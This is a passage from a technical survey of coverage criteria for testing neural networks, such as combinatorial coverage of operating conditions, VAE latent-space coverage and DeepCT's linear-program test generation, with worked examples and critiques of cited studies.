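The rules for excluding combinations need some care, because a combination that seems impossible can occur. A road is still dry in the first moments of a shower, for example. A rule against rain on a dry road would raise the coverage score by leaving out a real situation, perhaps one in which the road's appearance is changing quickly.

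### How the numbers grow

Scenarios multiply with every new category. Twenty categories with three values each give the following totals:

| What the data must cover | Number |
|---|---|
| Every scenario | 3,486,784,401 |
| Every triple of values | 30,780 |
| Every pair of values | 1,710 |

Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 cells for the triples, but their formula gives 30,780, since there are 1,140 groups of three categories with 27 cells each. The printed figure equals only nine cells per group.

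Covering every scenario takes at least one data point per scenario, so the data needed grow exponentially with the number of categories. In nn-dependability-kit, Cheng and colleagues say that practical lists can easily reach 40 categories. With only two values per category, 40 categories give about 1.1 trillion scenarios but 3,120 pair cells.

For a fixed k, the data needed grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of categories. The simplest proof gives each cell its own data points. With n categories, at most v values in each and weights no larger than $\beta$, this takes at most

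$$\binom{n}{k}\,v^k\,\beta^k$$

data points. The real requirement is usually much smaller, because one scene with 20 categories hits 190 pair cells at once. The polynomial result also depends on keeping k small. When k equals n, each cell is a complete scenario and the exponential growth is back.

The second difficulty is computing the score. With constraints and all weights equal to one, the denominator for full scenarios is the number of scenarios that satisfy every constraint. Cheng and colleagues prove that computing this coverage exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of problems about counting solutions. No known method solves #P-hard problems quickly in all cases.

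Projection replaces the count with a simpler question, which is whether each cell contains at least one permitted scenario. For a single cell, this question is in NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a solution can be checked quickly, even though finding one may take a long time. Cheng and colleagues conclude that computing k-projection coverage is in NP, though more exactly the calculation consists of a polynomial number of NP questions, one per cell. Without constraints, every cell is feasible, so no search is needed and the calculation is in P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. These are worst-case results, and a modern solver should easily handle a list of road conditions with a few short rules.

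### How much completeness do aviation regulators want?

Some engineers think projection coverage is not enough. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness, but that its guidance leaves open how to demonstrate this. They divide each condition into ranges and require at least one data point for every combination of ranges across all the conditions, except combinations that are provably impossible or not critical.

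Their case study is a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They start with 100 ranges for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, and 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest. These four variables alone have 6,144,000 full combinations but only 17,264 pair cells. The database had 1.97 million rows, fewer than one per full combination. Using a single range for the other aircraft's vertical speed, as Stefani and colleagues do, reduces the number of full combinations to 192,000.

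Covering pairs of values is not enough here because the danger can depend on three values together. Suppose another aircraft is 500 feet above and the gap is closing at 1,500 feet per minute. The altitudes will match in 20 seconds. If the aircraft are closest in 20 seconds, they may collide, but if they are closest in 60 seconds, they will be 1,000 feet apart in altitude by then. Tests could include every pair of these three values in safe encounters and never include the dangerous combination of all three.

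Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, say that another part of EASA's guidance anticipates pairwise coverage of the operating parameters. They also distinguish complete data, which span the combinations of conditions, from representative data, which follow the distribution prescribed for the ODD. Completeness in this sense is a form of test adequacy.

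A data set can easily have one property without the other. A collection with one photograph for each of the 72 motorway scenarios covers them all, but half its photographs show the road at night. If only a tenth of the driving happens at night, accuracy on this collection is a poor estimate of accuracy on the road. A representative collection, however, may contain no examples of rare combinations.

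### Comparing two data sets

Combinatorial coverage, as used for machine-learning data, is projection coverage with all weights equal to one. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues allow the factors to include the correct answer as well as properties of the input.

Including the answer in the combinations is useful when the network might learn a shortcut. The slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describe a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but detected snow instead. Its data lacked combinations such as a husky in snow or a wolf in a town. Checking animals and backgrounds separately would have missed this gap, because the data had plenty of huskies and plenty of snow.

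The denominator requires someone to decide which combinations are valid. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure that avoids this by comparing two data sets with each other. If $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the sets of t-way combinations that appear in data sets $A$ and $B$, then

$$\mathrm{SDCC}_t(A,B)=\frac{|A_t\setminus B_t|}{|A_t|}.$$

Set-difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) is the share of the combinations in the first data set that are missing from the second. It ranges from zero, when none are missing, to one, when all are, so a high value means a large gap, despite the word "coverage" in the name.

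Take two images for training and two for testing, with three conditions each:

| Data set | Weather | Time | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | sunny | day | dry |
| Training | rainy | day | wet |
| Test | rainy | day | wet |
| Test | rainy | night | wet |

The test images contain five pairs: rainy day, rainy and wet, wet by day, rainy night, and wet by night. The last two are missing from the training images, so the set difference is 2/5, or 40%. The training images contain six pairs, and the three from the sunny image are missing from the test images, so the set difference in the other direction is 3/6, or 50%. The first figure measures the share of test pairs that are new to the network, and the second measures the share of training pairs that the test leaves out.

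The slides by Lanus and colleagues compare images from northern and southern California that were used to train networks to recognise planes. The northern images contained 98% of the southern combinations, while the southern images contained only 88% of the northern ones, so the set differences are 2% and 12%. This asymmetry matters when a developer moves a trained network from one region to the other.

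The set difference omits combinations missing from both data sets. The northern images covered 93% of the combinations under consideration and the southern ones 83%. If these percentages refer to the same list, about 82% of the combinations were in both data sets and about 6% were in neither. Neither set difference would change if those 6% were removed from the list.

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, discuss when it is safe to ignore such combinations. With a very large data set and many physical constraints, one may be able to assume that every relevant combination appears somewhere. A small driving simulation, however, may include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine but never snow in sunshine, which a car could easily encounter. They suggest also measuring the two data sets together against all possible combinations, which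 again requires deciding which combinations are possible.

### Have the experts listed the right conditions?

All these scores depend on which conditions someone chose to list. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' criteria are incomplete, and they assume that the conditions are largely independent. In the toolbox paper, they claim only a relative form of completeness.

The score depends heavily on which conditions are listed. If the curvature is the same in all six motorway photographs, leaving curvature off the list removes 27 cells, of which the photographs cover only nine. The same photographs then cover 23 of the remaining 30 cells, and the score rises from 56.1% to 76.7% because the list no longer includes the condition they cover least well.

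The experiment by Cody and colleagues gives some evidence from a trained network. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright MNIST digits and tested it on rotated ones. Their first three factors were the digit itself, whether it belongs to a group of digits with a closed loop (0, 6, 8 and 9), and how much ink the image contains. The last two hardly change when an image turns. They added a fourth factor using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and then reconstruct them. This factor is the region of the autoencoder's latent space into which an image falls. They then measured the pairwise set differences:

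| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright combinations missing from rotated images | Rotated combinations missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the first set difference rises. In earlier trials without the fourth factor, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. The first three factors are sensible descriptions of a handwritten digit, but they contain almost no information about rotation, which caused the network to fail. The experimenters could add a factor that responded to rotation because they knew they were going to change it, but experts listing road conditions usually don't know in advance what will change.

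The set difference in the last column is also an unreliable warning of low accuracy here. It seems the natural one to use because it measures how much of the test is new to the network, but it is 7% both at 15°, where accuracy is 95%, and at 75°, where accuracy is 20%. Seven angles of one transformation are too few to show which direction of the set difference predicts accuracy better in general.

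Cody and colleagues' factors are not independent either. A digit's identity determines whether it has a closed loop, so only 10 of the 20 combinations of those two factors can occur. Ordinary coverage would require an expert to rule out the other 10 with constraints.

Real accidents can also involve conditions that few people would think to list. NIST attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The motorway list has no category for the colour, height or angle of another vehicle. Even if it included all four factors, full coverage at k = 2 would not guarantee a test of the fatal combination, because six different images could each contain one of its six pairs.

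One can check the list against recorded driving. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover. The second is the share of the driving data that falls within the experts' catalogue of scenario categories. A low value of the second measure is a sign that vehicles are meeting situations the catalogue leaves out. But this measure can't reveal a situation that nobody has recorded, or a condition such as a truck's colour if the categories are broad enough to include trucks of every colour.

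### Labels, and differences within a cell

Cheng and colleagues state in their work on dependability metrics that scenario coverage requires a label for every operating condition of every data point. Labeling takes almost no work in a simulator, because the tester sets the weather and the road. For recorded images, people or another program have to add the labels.

With five categories, one wrong label puts a photograph in the wrong cell for four of the ten pairs of categories. If the only photograph labelled as a wet road at night shows a dry road, that cell counts towards the score even though it should be empty. Such errors affect rare combinations most, since there may be no second photograph to fill the cell.

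Even when the labels are correct, inputs in the same cell can differ. Testers group inputs that they expect the system to treat alike into equivalence classes, so that they can test one example from each. Cheng and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, highly recommends analysing such classes when designing tests. But a neural network won't necessarily treat the inputs in a cell alike. DeepXplore's photograph of a bend and its slightly darker copy would probably have the same weather, time and curvature labels, but the network failed only on the darker one.

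Smaller cells reduce the problem, but there are more of them to cover. Splitting "rainy" into "drizzle", "steady rain" and "downpour" would give the motorway weather category five values and raise the number of pair cells from 57 to 75. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower ranges for the more critical conditions, because wide ranges can hide dangerous gaps but narrow ones multiply the number of combinations. They regard covering a cell as necessary but not sufficient for correct behaviour. Kuhn and colleagues similarly say that covering every equivalence class in ordinary software gives no strong assurance of finding every fault.

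## How is coverage defined over learned features?

Counting operating conditions requires labels, which most images lack. Neuron coverage needs no labels, but the score depends on the network being tested. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) points out that two equally good networks can get very different neuron coverage from the same tests merely because their activation functions differ. Developers may also retrain a network hundreds of times while tuning it, and they would have to measure neuron coverage again for every version.

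Some researchers therefore use a generative model to find the factors. The model learns only from the images, so a test set's score does not depend on the network being tested.

### Variational autoencoders

The usual choice is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of autoencoder. One neural network, the encoder, turns an image into a few numbers called latent variables, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards independent standard normal distributions, meaning bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (Strictly, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent variable, but the criteria below use only the mean.)

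A latent variable with a known distribution is easy to turn into a factor with a few values. For example, cutting a standard normal variable at −0.43 and 0.43 gives three sections of equal probability. If the variable happened to encode stroke thickness in handwritten digits, the sections would correspond to thin, medium and thick strokes.

### Manifold combination coverage

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed to count combinations of these sections. A manifold here is the small region of all possible images in which real images lie, and the latent variables act as coordinates on it. With d latent variables and s sections for each,

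$$\text{manifold combination coverage}=\frac{\text{number of section combinations hit}}{s^d}.$$

They add that one can define a t-way version in the same way, which has $\binom{d}{t}s^t$ cells. Their own example has eight latent variables and three sections:

| What the tests must cover | Cells | Cells that one image hits |
|---|---|---|
| All eight variables together | 6,561 | 1 (0.02%) |
| Every triple of variables | 1,512 | 56 (3.7%) |
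| Every pair of variables | 252 | 28 (11.1%) |

As with importance-driven coverage, a test set can never hit more cells of the full version than it has images. The number of cells also grows very quickly. With 63 latent variables and 20 sections each, the full version has about $9\times10^{81}$ cells.

Byun and Rayadurgam trained a VAE on MNIST and measured the coverage achieved by EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 images of each digit. They compared this measure with neuron coverage and neuron boundary coverage, the share of DeepGauge's corner-case regions that the tests enter.

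| Images | Manifold combination | Neuron | Neuron boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit only (range over the ten digits) | 14.1–29.9% | 73.3–73.4% | 0.5–6.7% |
| All ten digits | 83.6% | 73.5% | 14.6% |
| MNIST training images | 88.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |

Neuron coverage is nearly the same for a set of only sevens as for a set with every digit, while manifold coverage differs clearly between the two. The association between the items being covered and the digits, measured by Cramér's V (0 for none, 1 for complete), was 0.83 for manifold cells, 0.42 for neuron boundary coverage and 0.13 for neuron coverage.

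However, the cells mix digits more than one might expect from the figure of 0.83. The ten single-digit scores add up to 214.6%, against 83.6% for all the digits together, so the average covered cell contains images of 2.6 different digits. An image of a 4 can therefore cover a cell that also contains 9s, even if the tests include no 9 from that cell. One could fix this by adding the correct label as another factor, as Cody and colleagues did for their digits.

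EMNIST scored about as high on manifold coverage as the MNIST training images, and Byun and Rayadurgam conclude from this that manifold coverage was a good measure of completeness. The scores show only that the two collections of handwritten digits spread over much the same cells. A VAE learns its latent variables from the training data, so if no training photograph shows snow, nothing in training would lead it to use a latent variable for snow. A test set could then score 100% without containing any snowy scenes.

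Byun and colleagues later refined the definition because a trained VAE never matches the normal distribution perfectly and its latent variables remain somewhat correlated. They divide each variable into sections that contain equal numbers of encoded training images. In their illustration, with two latent variables and ten sections each, 45 images of digits, deliberately excluding 2s and 6s, cover 34 of the 100 cells. Running the decoder on some of the empty cells produces 2s and 6s, which shows the tester what is missing.

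They also checked whether the criterion helps select a balanced test set. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept each one that raised coverage, up to 10,000 images. They then compared the mix of classes or steering angles in the selection with the mix in the training data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the selections scored between 0.95 and 0.99, which is no better than random selection. For driving images, they scored between 0.76 and 0.81, against 0.64 for random selection and 0.65 to 0.76 for the neuron-based criteria. This comparison tests how closely the selections match the training data on only one property of each image, so it is limited evidence that they contain many kinds of scene.

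### Input Distribution Coverage

An encoder assigns latent variables to any image, including random noise, so noise can raise manifold coverage. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) make this criticism in *Input Distribution Coverage*, along with three others: some latent variables carry no information, some combinations are very improbable, and covering every full combination is infeasible. Their criterion, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), is meant to address all four problems.

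The worked example uses four images for a network trained on dSprites, a synthetic dataset of images, each showing a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background.

1. **Reject unfamiliar images.** An out-of-distribution detector looks for images unlike the training data. The main one that Dola and colleagues use estimates how probable an image is under a VAE, trains the encoder further on that one image, and measures how much the estimate improves. A familiar image improves little. They set the threshold with images from other sources, such as handwritten digits and random noise. One of the four images is entirely black, and the detector rejects it.
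2. **Encode the rest.** The encoder turns each of the three remaining images into ten latent variables.
3. **Drop uninformative variables.** Five of the ten stay close to zero whatever the image shows, so they are left out. Dola and colleagues then check how far each image lies from the origin in the remaining five dimensions. Distances between 0.25 and 5.22 should include 99.99% of the distribution, and all three images fall within this range.
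4. **Partition.** Each of the five variables gets four sections of equal probability, with cuts at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
5. **Count combinations.** For t = 1 there are 5 × 4 = 20 cells, and the three images hit 11 of them, so the coverage is 55%.

For any t, the score is the number of t-way cells that the accepted images hit, divided by the number of feasible t-way cells. The raw score again has a minimum, which is 25% in this example because one image hits five of the 20 cells. The main experiments use triples and 20 sections per variable, so one image scores only 0.0125% and the minimum hardly matters.

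In this definition, a cell is feasible if some point in it lies within the permitted distances from the origin, even if no real image could correspond to that point. This rule excludes no cells in the main experiments. With 20 sections, the outermost section of a variable starts 1.64 from zero, so even a cell made of three outermost sections starts only 2.85 from the origin, well inside the outer limit. The other variables can take values that put a point in the cell beyond the inner limit.

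Some of the remaining cells may be impossible to hit. Dola and colleagues describe a VAE for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags. One of the VAE's 15 informative variables has nine sections that they say no image can reach. A fifth of all triples of variables include that one, so about 9% of the cells are out of reach and the score cannot exceed 91%.

### Does the score follow the diversity of the images?

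dSprites is useful for this question because its makers built it from five known features. There are three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions in each direction, which gives 737,280 images. Dola and colleagues started with images that had only some values of one feature, such as the two smallest sizes, and compared two ways of enlarging the set. They either added images with a new value, or added many more images with the values already present. For the score, they used triples of latent variables with ten sections each, or 10,000 cells.

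With images of two sizes, the median score was 60.6%. Adding about 12,300 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it to only 63.2%. Across the experiment, adding new values raised the score more than adding images with existing values in 585 of 750 comparisons (78%). The difference was statistically clear for shape, size and both positions.

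The result for orientation was not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.99. Dola and colleagues attribute this to symmetry, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. Once the orientations in the test set span a quarter turn, further orientations add no new images of squares. If this explanation is right, the score reflects visible differences between images. That is reasonable, but it means the score can't confirm that a test set includes every value on a person's list of conditions.

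dSprites is also about the easiest case possible. It has five independent features, and all the VAEs in this experiment found five informative latent variables. Dola and colleagues didn't use the filter here either, because every image came from dSprites itself. They acknowledge that few collections have known features, which makes it hard to tell how far the result generalises.

They tried something similar with real digits by splitting the MNIST test images into those that tilt left and those that tilt right. For comparison, they used DeepCrime, a mutation testing tool that plants faults in a network's development process and measures the share of them that a test set detects.

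| Test images | IDC score | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, tilted left | 36.3% | 100% |
| MNIST, tilted right | 32.8% | 93.3% |
| MNIST, all | 59.3% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shoes and bags | 25.2% | 91.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 36.7% | 80.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, all | 57.0% | 100% |

The IDC score falls much more than the mutation score when one kind of image is missing. But the test sets missing a kind of image are also smaller, and the comparison includes no random subset of the same size. If images were spread evenly over the cells, 10,000 random images would hit about 71% of the cells and 5,000 would hit about 46%, so halving the test set would lower its score by 35% without removing any kind of image. The two MNIST scores are 39% and 45% below the score for the full set, so much of the fall may be due to size alone.

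Another experiment compared IDC with six neuron-based criteria. Dola and colleagues started with the full MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and added 1,000 images at a time from nine kinds of automatically generated test, including rotated, blurred and sheared copies. They used the filter to remove unfamiliar images before measuring the scores. IDC rose by at least 1% in 20 of 25 cases. It was significantly more sensitive than four of the six criteria, including neuron coverage, but not significantly more sensitive than strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons that exceed their highest output on the training data, or distance-based surprise coverage, which measures how unusual an input's neuron outputs are.

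The settings help explain this sensitivity. Dola and colleagues chose triples because pairs filled up too early, and 20 sections because no ordinary test set then scored above 80%, which left plenty of room for the score to rise. With fewer sections, the same images could have looked redundant.

### Latent variables are not named features

Training a VAE does not guarantee that a latent variable will correspond to a feature people recognise. Dola and colleagues found tilt in their MNIST model, but their Fashion-MNIST models had no recognisable features, so they split the Fashion-MNIST images by type of object.

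They reply that IDC doesn't need recognisable features. Its sections span the whole range of every latent variable, so some combination of sections will include a feature however the VAE encodes it. This is true, but it weakens the case for testing only small combinations. Suppose a photograph is bright only when two latent variables are both high, and a third encodes the size of a car. A large car in bright light combines two features but needs three latent variables, so a test set could cover every pair of latent variables and never include it. The NIST group's interaction rule is about named factors, and a few of those may correspond to many latent variables.

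Coverage also depends on the choice of VAE. Dola and colleagues trained two models on CIFAR-10 with 64 latent variables each, but 11 were informative in one model and 63 in the other. If each informative variable is divided into 20 sections, triples of variables produce 1.3 million cells in the first model and 318 million in the second, for the same photographs. Random test sets also got different scores from different models, and the models that fitted the normal distribution best gave the highest scores.

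The direction of this last result follows from simple arithmetic. If the latent variables were independent and exactly normal, each triple of variables would have 8,000 equally likely cells. On average, 10,000 random images would miss about 29% of these cells, so the expected score would be about 71%, however many variables there were. A VAE with a poorer fit crowds the images into fewer cells and gives a lower score. A high score can therefore reflect a good VAE rather than a good test set, and scores from different models are not comparable. Dola and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the best fit. They also trained each dSprites model ten times and found that random variation between runs made little difference to their conclusions.

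### What happens to the rejected images?

The result also depends on the filter. Three detectors accepted 1,686, 1,845 and 1,628 of the same 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 images. The filter is the slowest part of the calculation. For 10,000 MNIST images, the main detector took 8,216 seconds, while a simple encoder took less than two seconds. Dola and colleagues suggest comparing detectors on the data in question, since a faster one cut the total time for CIFAR-10 from 11,047 seconds to 893.

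A more serious problem is that rejected images don't affect the score, although a network in use has to respond to every image from its camera. The detector rejected the vast majority of the MNIST images whose brightness had been changed, and some of those digits may still have been legible. Such a detector could also reject DeepXplore's darker photograph of a bend if the training data contain no dim scenes.

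Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, defends filtering because invalid inputs waste testing time and inflate coverage. That is a good reason to exclude random noise, but a weaker one to exclude fog or darkness. Dola and colleagues also point out that the tester can extend the permitted distances from the origin to include rarer images. This reaches unusual combinations of features that the VAE has learned, but it doesn't restore inputs that the detector has rejected.

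Byun and colleagues instead regard natural distortions, such as sensor noise or a change in brightness, as part of the data on which a network should work, and they included artificially corrupted images in their pool. Without a filter, however, an image of pure noise could fill a cell. A tester could keep such images out of the coverage count and still test the network on distorted images by keeping the filter and reporting the rejected images separately, together with the network's accuracy on them.

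### Combinations of labels

Some networks give an image several labels at once, such as "person", "dog" and "car". *ATOM* (Hu, Wu and colleagues) tests such networks without looking at their internals. LV-CIT, a combinatorial testing method for the same kind of network, uses the labels themselves as factors, so its criterion doesn't require a VAE. Each label is either present or absent, so each pair of labels has four cells: both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Twenty labels have over a million full combinations but only 760 pair cells. Covering pairs is useful if, for example, a network recognises dogs well when they are alone but overlooks them next to people. However, a test set can score 75% even if no two objects ever appear together, because twenty photographs that each show a different single object cover three of the four cells for every pair.

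## How are test cases generated to meet these criteria?

In ordinary combinatorial testing, a program can generate the entire test set before anyone runs a test. Engineers list the factors and their values, and a covering-array generator returns rows that together contain every t-way combination. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists ACTS, AETG, PICT and CASA among the tools that do this. Each row is a complete test because a tester can set the factors directly, for example by choosing Linux and IPv6.

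A row of neuron states, road conditions or latent sections only describes a test. The tester still has to produce an input that fits the description and determine the correct output for it.

Generating test cases is fairly easy when each factor is a change that a program can apply to an existing input. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) applies such changes in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about an image. It points out that the choice of factors determines what two-way coverage guarantees. Suppose the image and the question can each undergo four kinds of change at three strengths, which gives 12 variants of each. If the two factors are the image variant and the question variant, covering all pairs takes all 144 combinations. If the kind and strength of each change are separate factors, there are four factors, and 16 tests can cover every pair of values. But a failure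 that needs a heavily blurred image and a slightly misspelt question depends on all four factors, so the 16 tests can miss it.

### DeepCT: solving for a pair of neuron states

For neuron combinations, DeepCT has to calculate an input that puts the neurons in the required states. Ma and colleagues start from seed images, which are test images that the network already classifies correctly. For each seed, DeepCT works through the layers in order and repeats these steps:

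1. Look up which on/off cells of the layer the tests made from this seed have not hit.
2. Pick one of these cells at random.
3. Solve for an image that hits the cell while changing the seed as little as possible. The size of a change is the largest change to any single pixel.
4. Run the new image through the network and tick off every cell that it hits. Remove the chosen cell from the list too, even if the image missed it.
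5. Stop when the list is empty or time runs out.

Step 3 uses a linear program, which is a problem of minimising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle such problems well, but a neural network is not linear, because ReLU treats positive and negative sums differently. Ma and colleagues take their solution from Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, who fix the on/off states of the neurons in advance. Write $u$ for a neuron's sum and $v$ for its output after ReLU. Then each neuron gets one of two sets of constraints:

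$$\text{on: } u\ge 0,\; v=u \qquad\qquad \text{off: } u<0,\; v=0.$$

The sum $u$ is also linear, because it is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Fixing which neurons are on therefore leaves no nonlinear step.

The toy network from the earlier sections is small enough to do this by hand. Its first layer computes $4x_1+x_2$, $-2x_2$ and $-x_1+x_2$. The seed (0, 1) gives the first-layer pattern 101. For every input with that pattern, the first layer's outputs are $4x_1+x_2$, 0 and $-x_1+x_2$, and the sums in the second layer simplify to

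$$7x_1+3x_2,\qquad 17x_1-2x_2,\qquad -13x_1+8x_2.$$

At the seed these are 3, −2 and 8, so the second layer's pattern is also 101. Suppose that no test has yet turned on its first two neurons together. The linear program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise } d \text{ subject to}\quad & |x_1-0|\le d,\quad |x_2-1|\le d,\\ & 7x_1+3x_2>0,\quad 17x_1-2x_2>0,\\ & 4x_1+x_2>0,\quad -2x_2\le 0,\quad -x_1+x_2>0,\end{aligned}$$

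with both inputs between 0 and 1. The second line describes the wanted cell, and the third keeps the first layer's pattern unchanged. The smallest possible change is just over 2/19, or about 0.105. For example, the input (0.106, 0.894) gives sums of about 3.4, 0.01 and 5.8, so all three neurons are on. This also hits a cell that the program was not aiming for, with the second and third neurons on together.

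Fixing the earlier pattern means that the linear program can't find solutions outside it. For example, the input (1, 0.5) has the first-layer pattern 100. If $a$ is the output of the one active neuron, the second layer's sums are $2a$, $3a$ and $-a$, so its third neuron can't turn on under this pattern. A linear program starting from (1, 0.5) would therefore have no solution, although the input (0, 1) turns that neuron on. Sun, Huang and Kroening's claim that their method returns a suitable pair of inputs whenever one exists can only be true within the fixed pattern.

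Choosing a better starting test helps. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also encodes activation patterns as linear programs. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), the concolic algorithm starts from the existing test that comes closest to meeting the current requirement. DeepCT instead works through its seeds one after another.

### Why linear programming scales badly

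Ma and colleagues' smaller network has only 160 hidden neurons but 18,112 pair cells. DeepCT generated an average of 4,073 tests per seed for the first layer and 8,032 by the end of the third. If the first layer's 64 neurons could be turned on and off independently, ten tests would be enough to cover all of that layer's pair cells.

DeepCT needs so many tests partly because each linear program targets one cell and finds an input as close to the seed as possible, so most neurons keep their original states. A covering array instead makes each test as different from the others as possible. DeepCT also starts again for every seed, because Ma and colleagues want to know whether small changes to that image can fool the network.

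The linear programs also grow with the network, because each has one variable for every pixel and two for every neuron it includes. Sun, Huang and Kroening consider the method suitable for small to medium-sized networks and say that applying it to millions of neurons is not trivial. Ma and colleagues, who ran their experiments on a computer cluster, call the solver's scalability a big concern.

Some common layers are also harder to encode. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) gives the example of max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values and needs specially designed linear constraints.

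For large networks, Sun, Huang and Kroening replace the linear program with a search that uses gradients, which measure how the network's output responds to small changes in the input. The search takes a limited number of steps and checks after each one whether the images meet the requirement. This scales much better, but a failed search no longer proves that no suitable images exist, even within one activation pattern.

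### An integer program for road scenes

For operating conditions, finding a row is separate from making the picture. Cheng and colleagues find each row with a 0-1 integer program, which is like a linear program except that every variable must be 0 or 1. Write $x_{i,j}$ for a variable that is 1 if the new scene has value $j$ in category $i$. A scene has exactly one value per category, so for each category

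$$\sum_j x_{i,j}=1.$$

Each cell $c$ that still needs data gets another variable, $y_c$, which should be 1 only if the new scene falls in that cell. If the cell combines value $a$ of category $i$ with value $b$ of category $m$, the program adds the constraint

$$0\le x_{i,a}+x_{m,b}-2y_c\le 1.$$

If the scene has both values, the two $x$ variables add up to 2 and the constraint forces $y_c=1$. Otherwise, it forces $y_c=0$. The program maximises the sum of all the $y_c$, which is the number of cells the scene would add. Rules that exclude impossible scenes become further constraints.

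Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that detects the car in front. They use six categories: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), road shape (straight or curved), number of lanes (one or two), current lane (first or second), whether there is a car ahead, and whether there is an oncoming car. Of the 70 pair cells, 69 are feasible, because a one-lane road has no second lane. The integer program has 13 variables for the values and at most 69 for the cells.

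They start with five existing images and add one generated image at a time. These are the first five generated scenes, reconstructed from the paper's coverage tables:

| Scene | Weather | Road | Lanes | Driving lane | Car ahead | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | sunny | straight | 2 | second | no | no |
| G2 | sunny | straight | 1 | first | yes | yes |
| G3 | cloudy | curved | 2 | second | yes | yes |
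| G4 | cloudy | straight | 1 | first | no | no |
| G5 | rainy | straight | 2 | second | no | no |

G1 and G2 have the same weather and a straight road but differ in everything else. This leaves a sunny bend missing, so a sixth scene, G6, adds one. The eleven images then cover all 69 feasible cells.

Five new scenes could have done the same job. The following set, together with the five existing images, also covers all 69 cells:

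| Weather | Road | Lanes | Driving lane | Car ahead | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | curved | 2 | second | yes | no |
| sunny | straight | 1 | first | no | yes |
| cloudy | curved | 2 | second | no | yes |
| cloudy | straight | 1 | first | yes | no |
| rainy | straight | 2 | second | no | no |

The integer program finds the best single scene to add next, but choosing the best scene each time doesn't necessarily produce the shortest list. One extra image hardly matters here, though it would matter more if each scene needed manual work. Cheng and colleagues say that producing images or videos for given driving scenarios takes huge human effort. They suggest extending the program to return several scenes at once.

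### Why triples are harder

Finding the smallest set of additional scenes is easy when the aim is only to cover single values and there are no constraints. The program fills the missing values in every category in parallel and stops when the category with the most missing values is complete.

For triples, Cheng and colleagues prove that choosing even one scene well is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether true and false values can be chosen to satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z". This clause fails only when x is false, y is true and z is false. The proof turns each variable into a category and, for each clause, adds a data point in the cell where that clause fails. That point's other categories get a dummy value with weight zero, so they don't count.

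A new scene that adds a cell for every group of three categories must avoid every occupied cell, so it satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding the best scene would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. For pairs, Cheng and colleagues cite a survey that lists the difficulty of finding a minimum test set as an open question.

This is again a worst-case result. For pairs, even forty categories with two values each give a modest integer program.

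### From a list of values to a picture

Cheng and colleagues turn a row into an image with a plug-in they wrote for Carla, an open-source driving simulator. The plug-in reads the row's values, sets the weather, camera angle and correct answer, runs the simulation, and takes a snapshot from the simulated car.

Simulated images may not look like photographs, so the tool can also use Pix2Pix, an image-generating network, to make more realistic ones. Carla produces a segmentation image, which marks what kind of object each pixel belongs to, and Pix2Pix converts it into a realistic picture. The tester knows where the cars should be, but the picture may not show them clearly. For example, a distant car that occupies a few pixels of the segmentation image could become a grey smudge that no detector or person would recognise.

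### CIT4DNN: covering arrays in latent space

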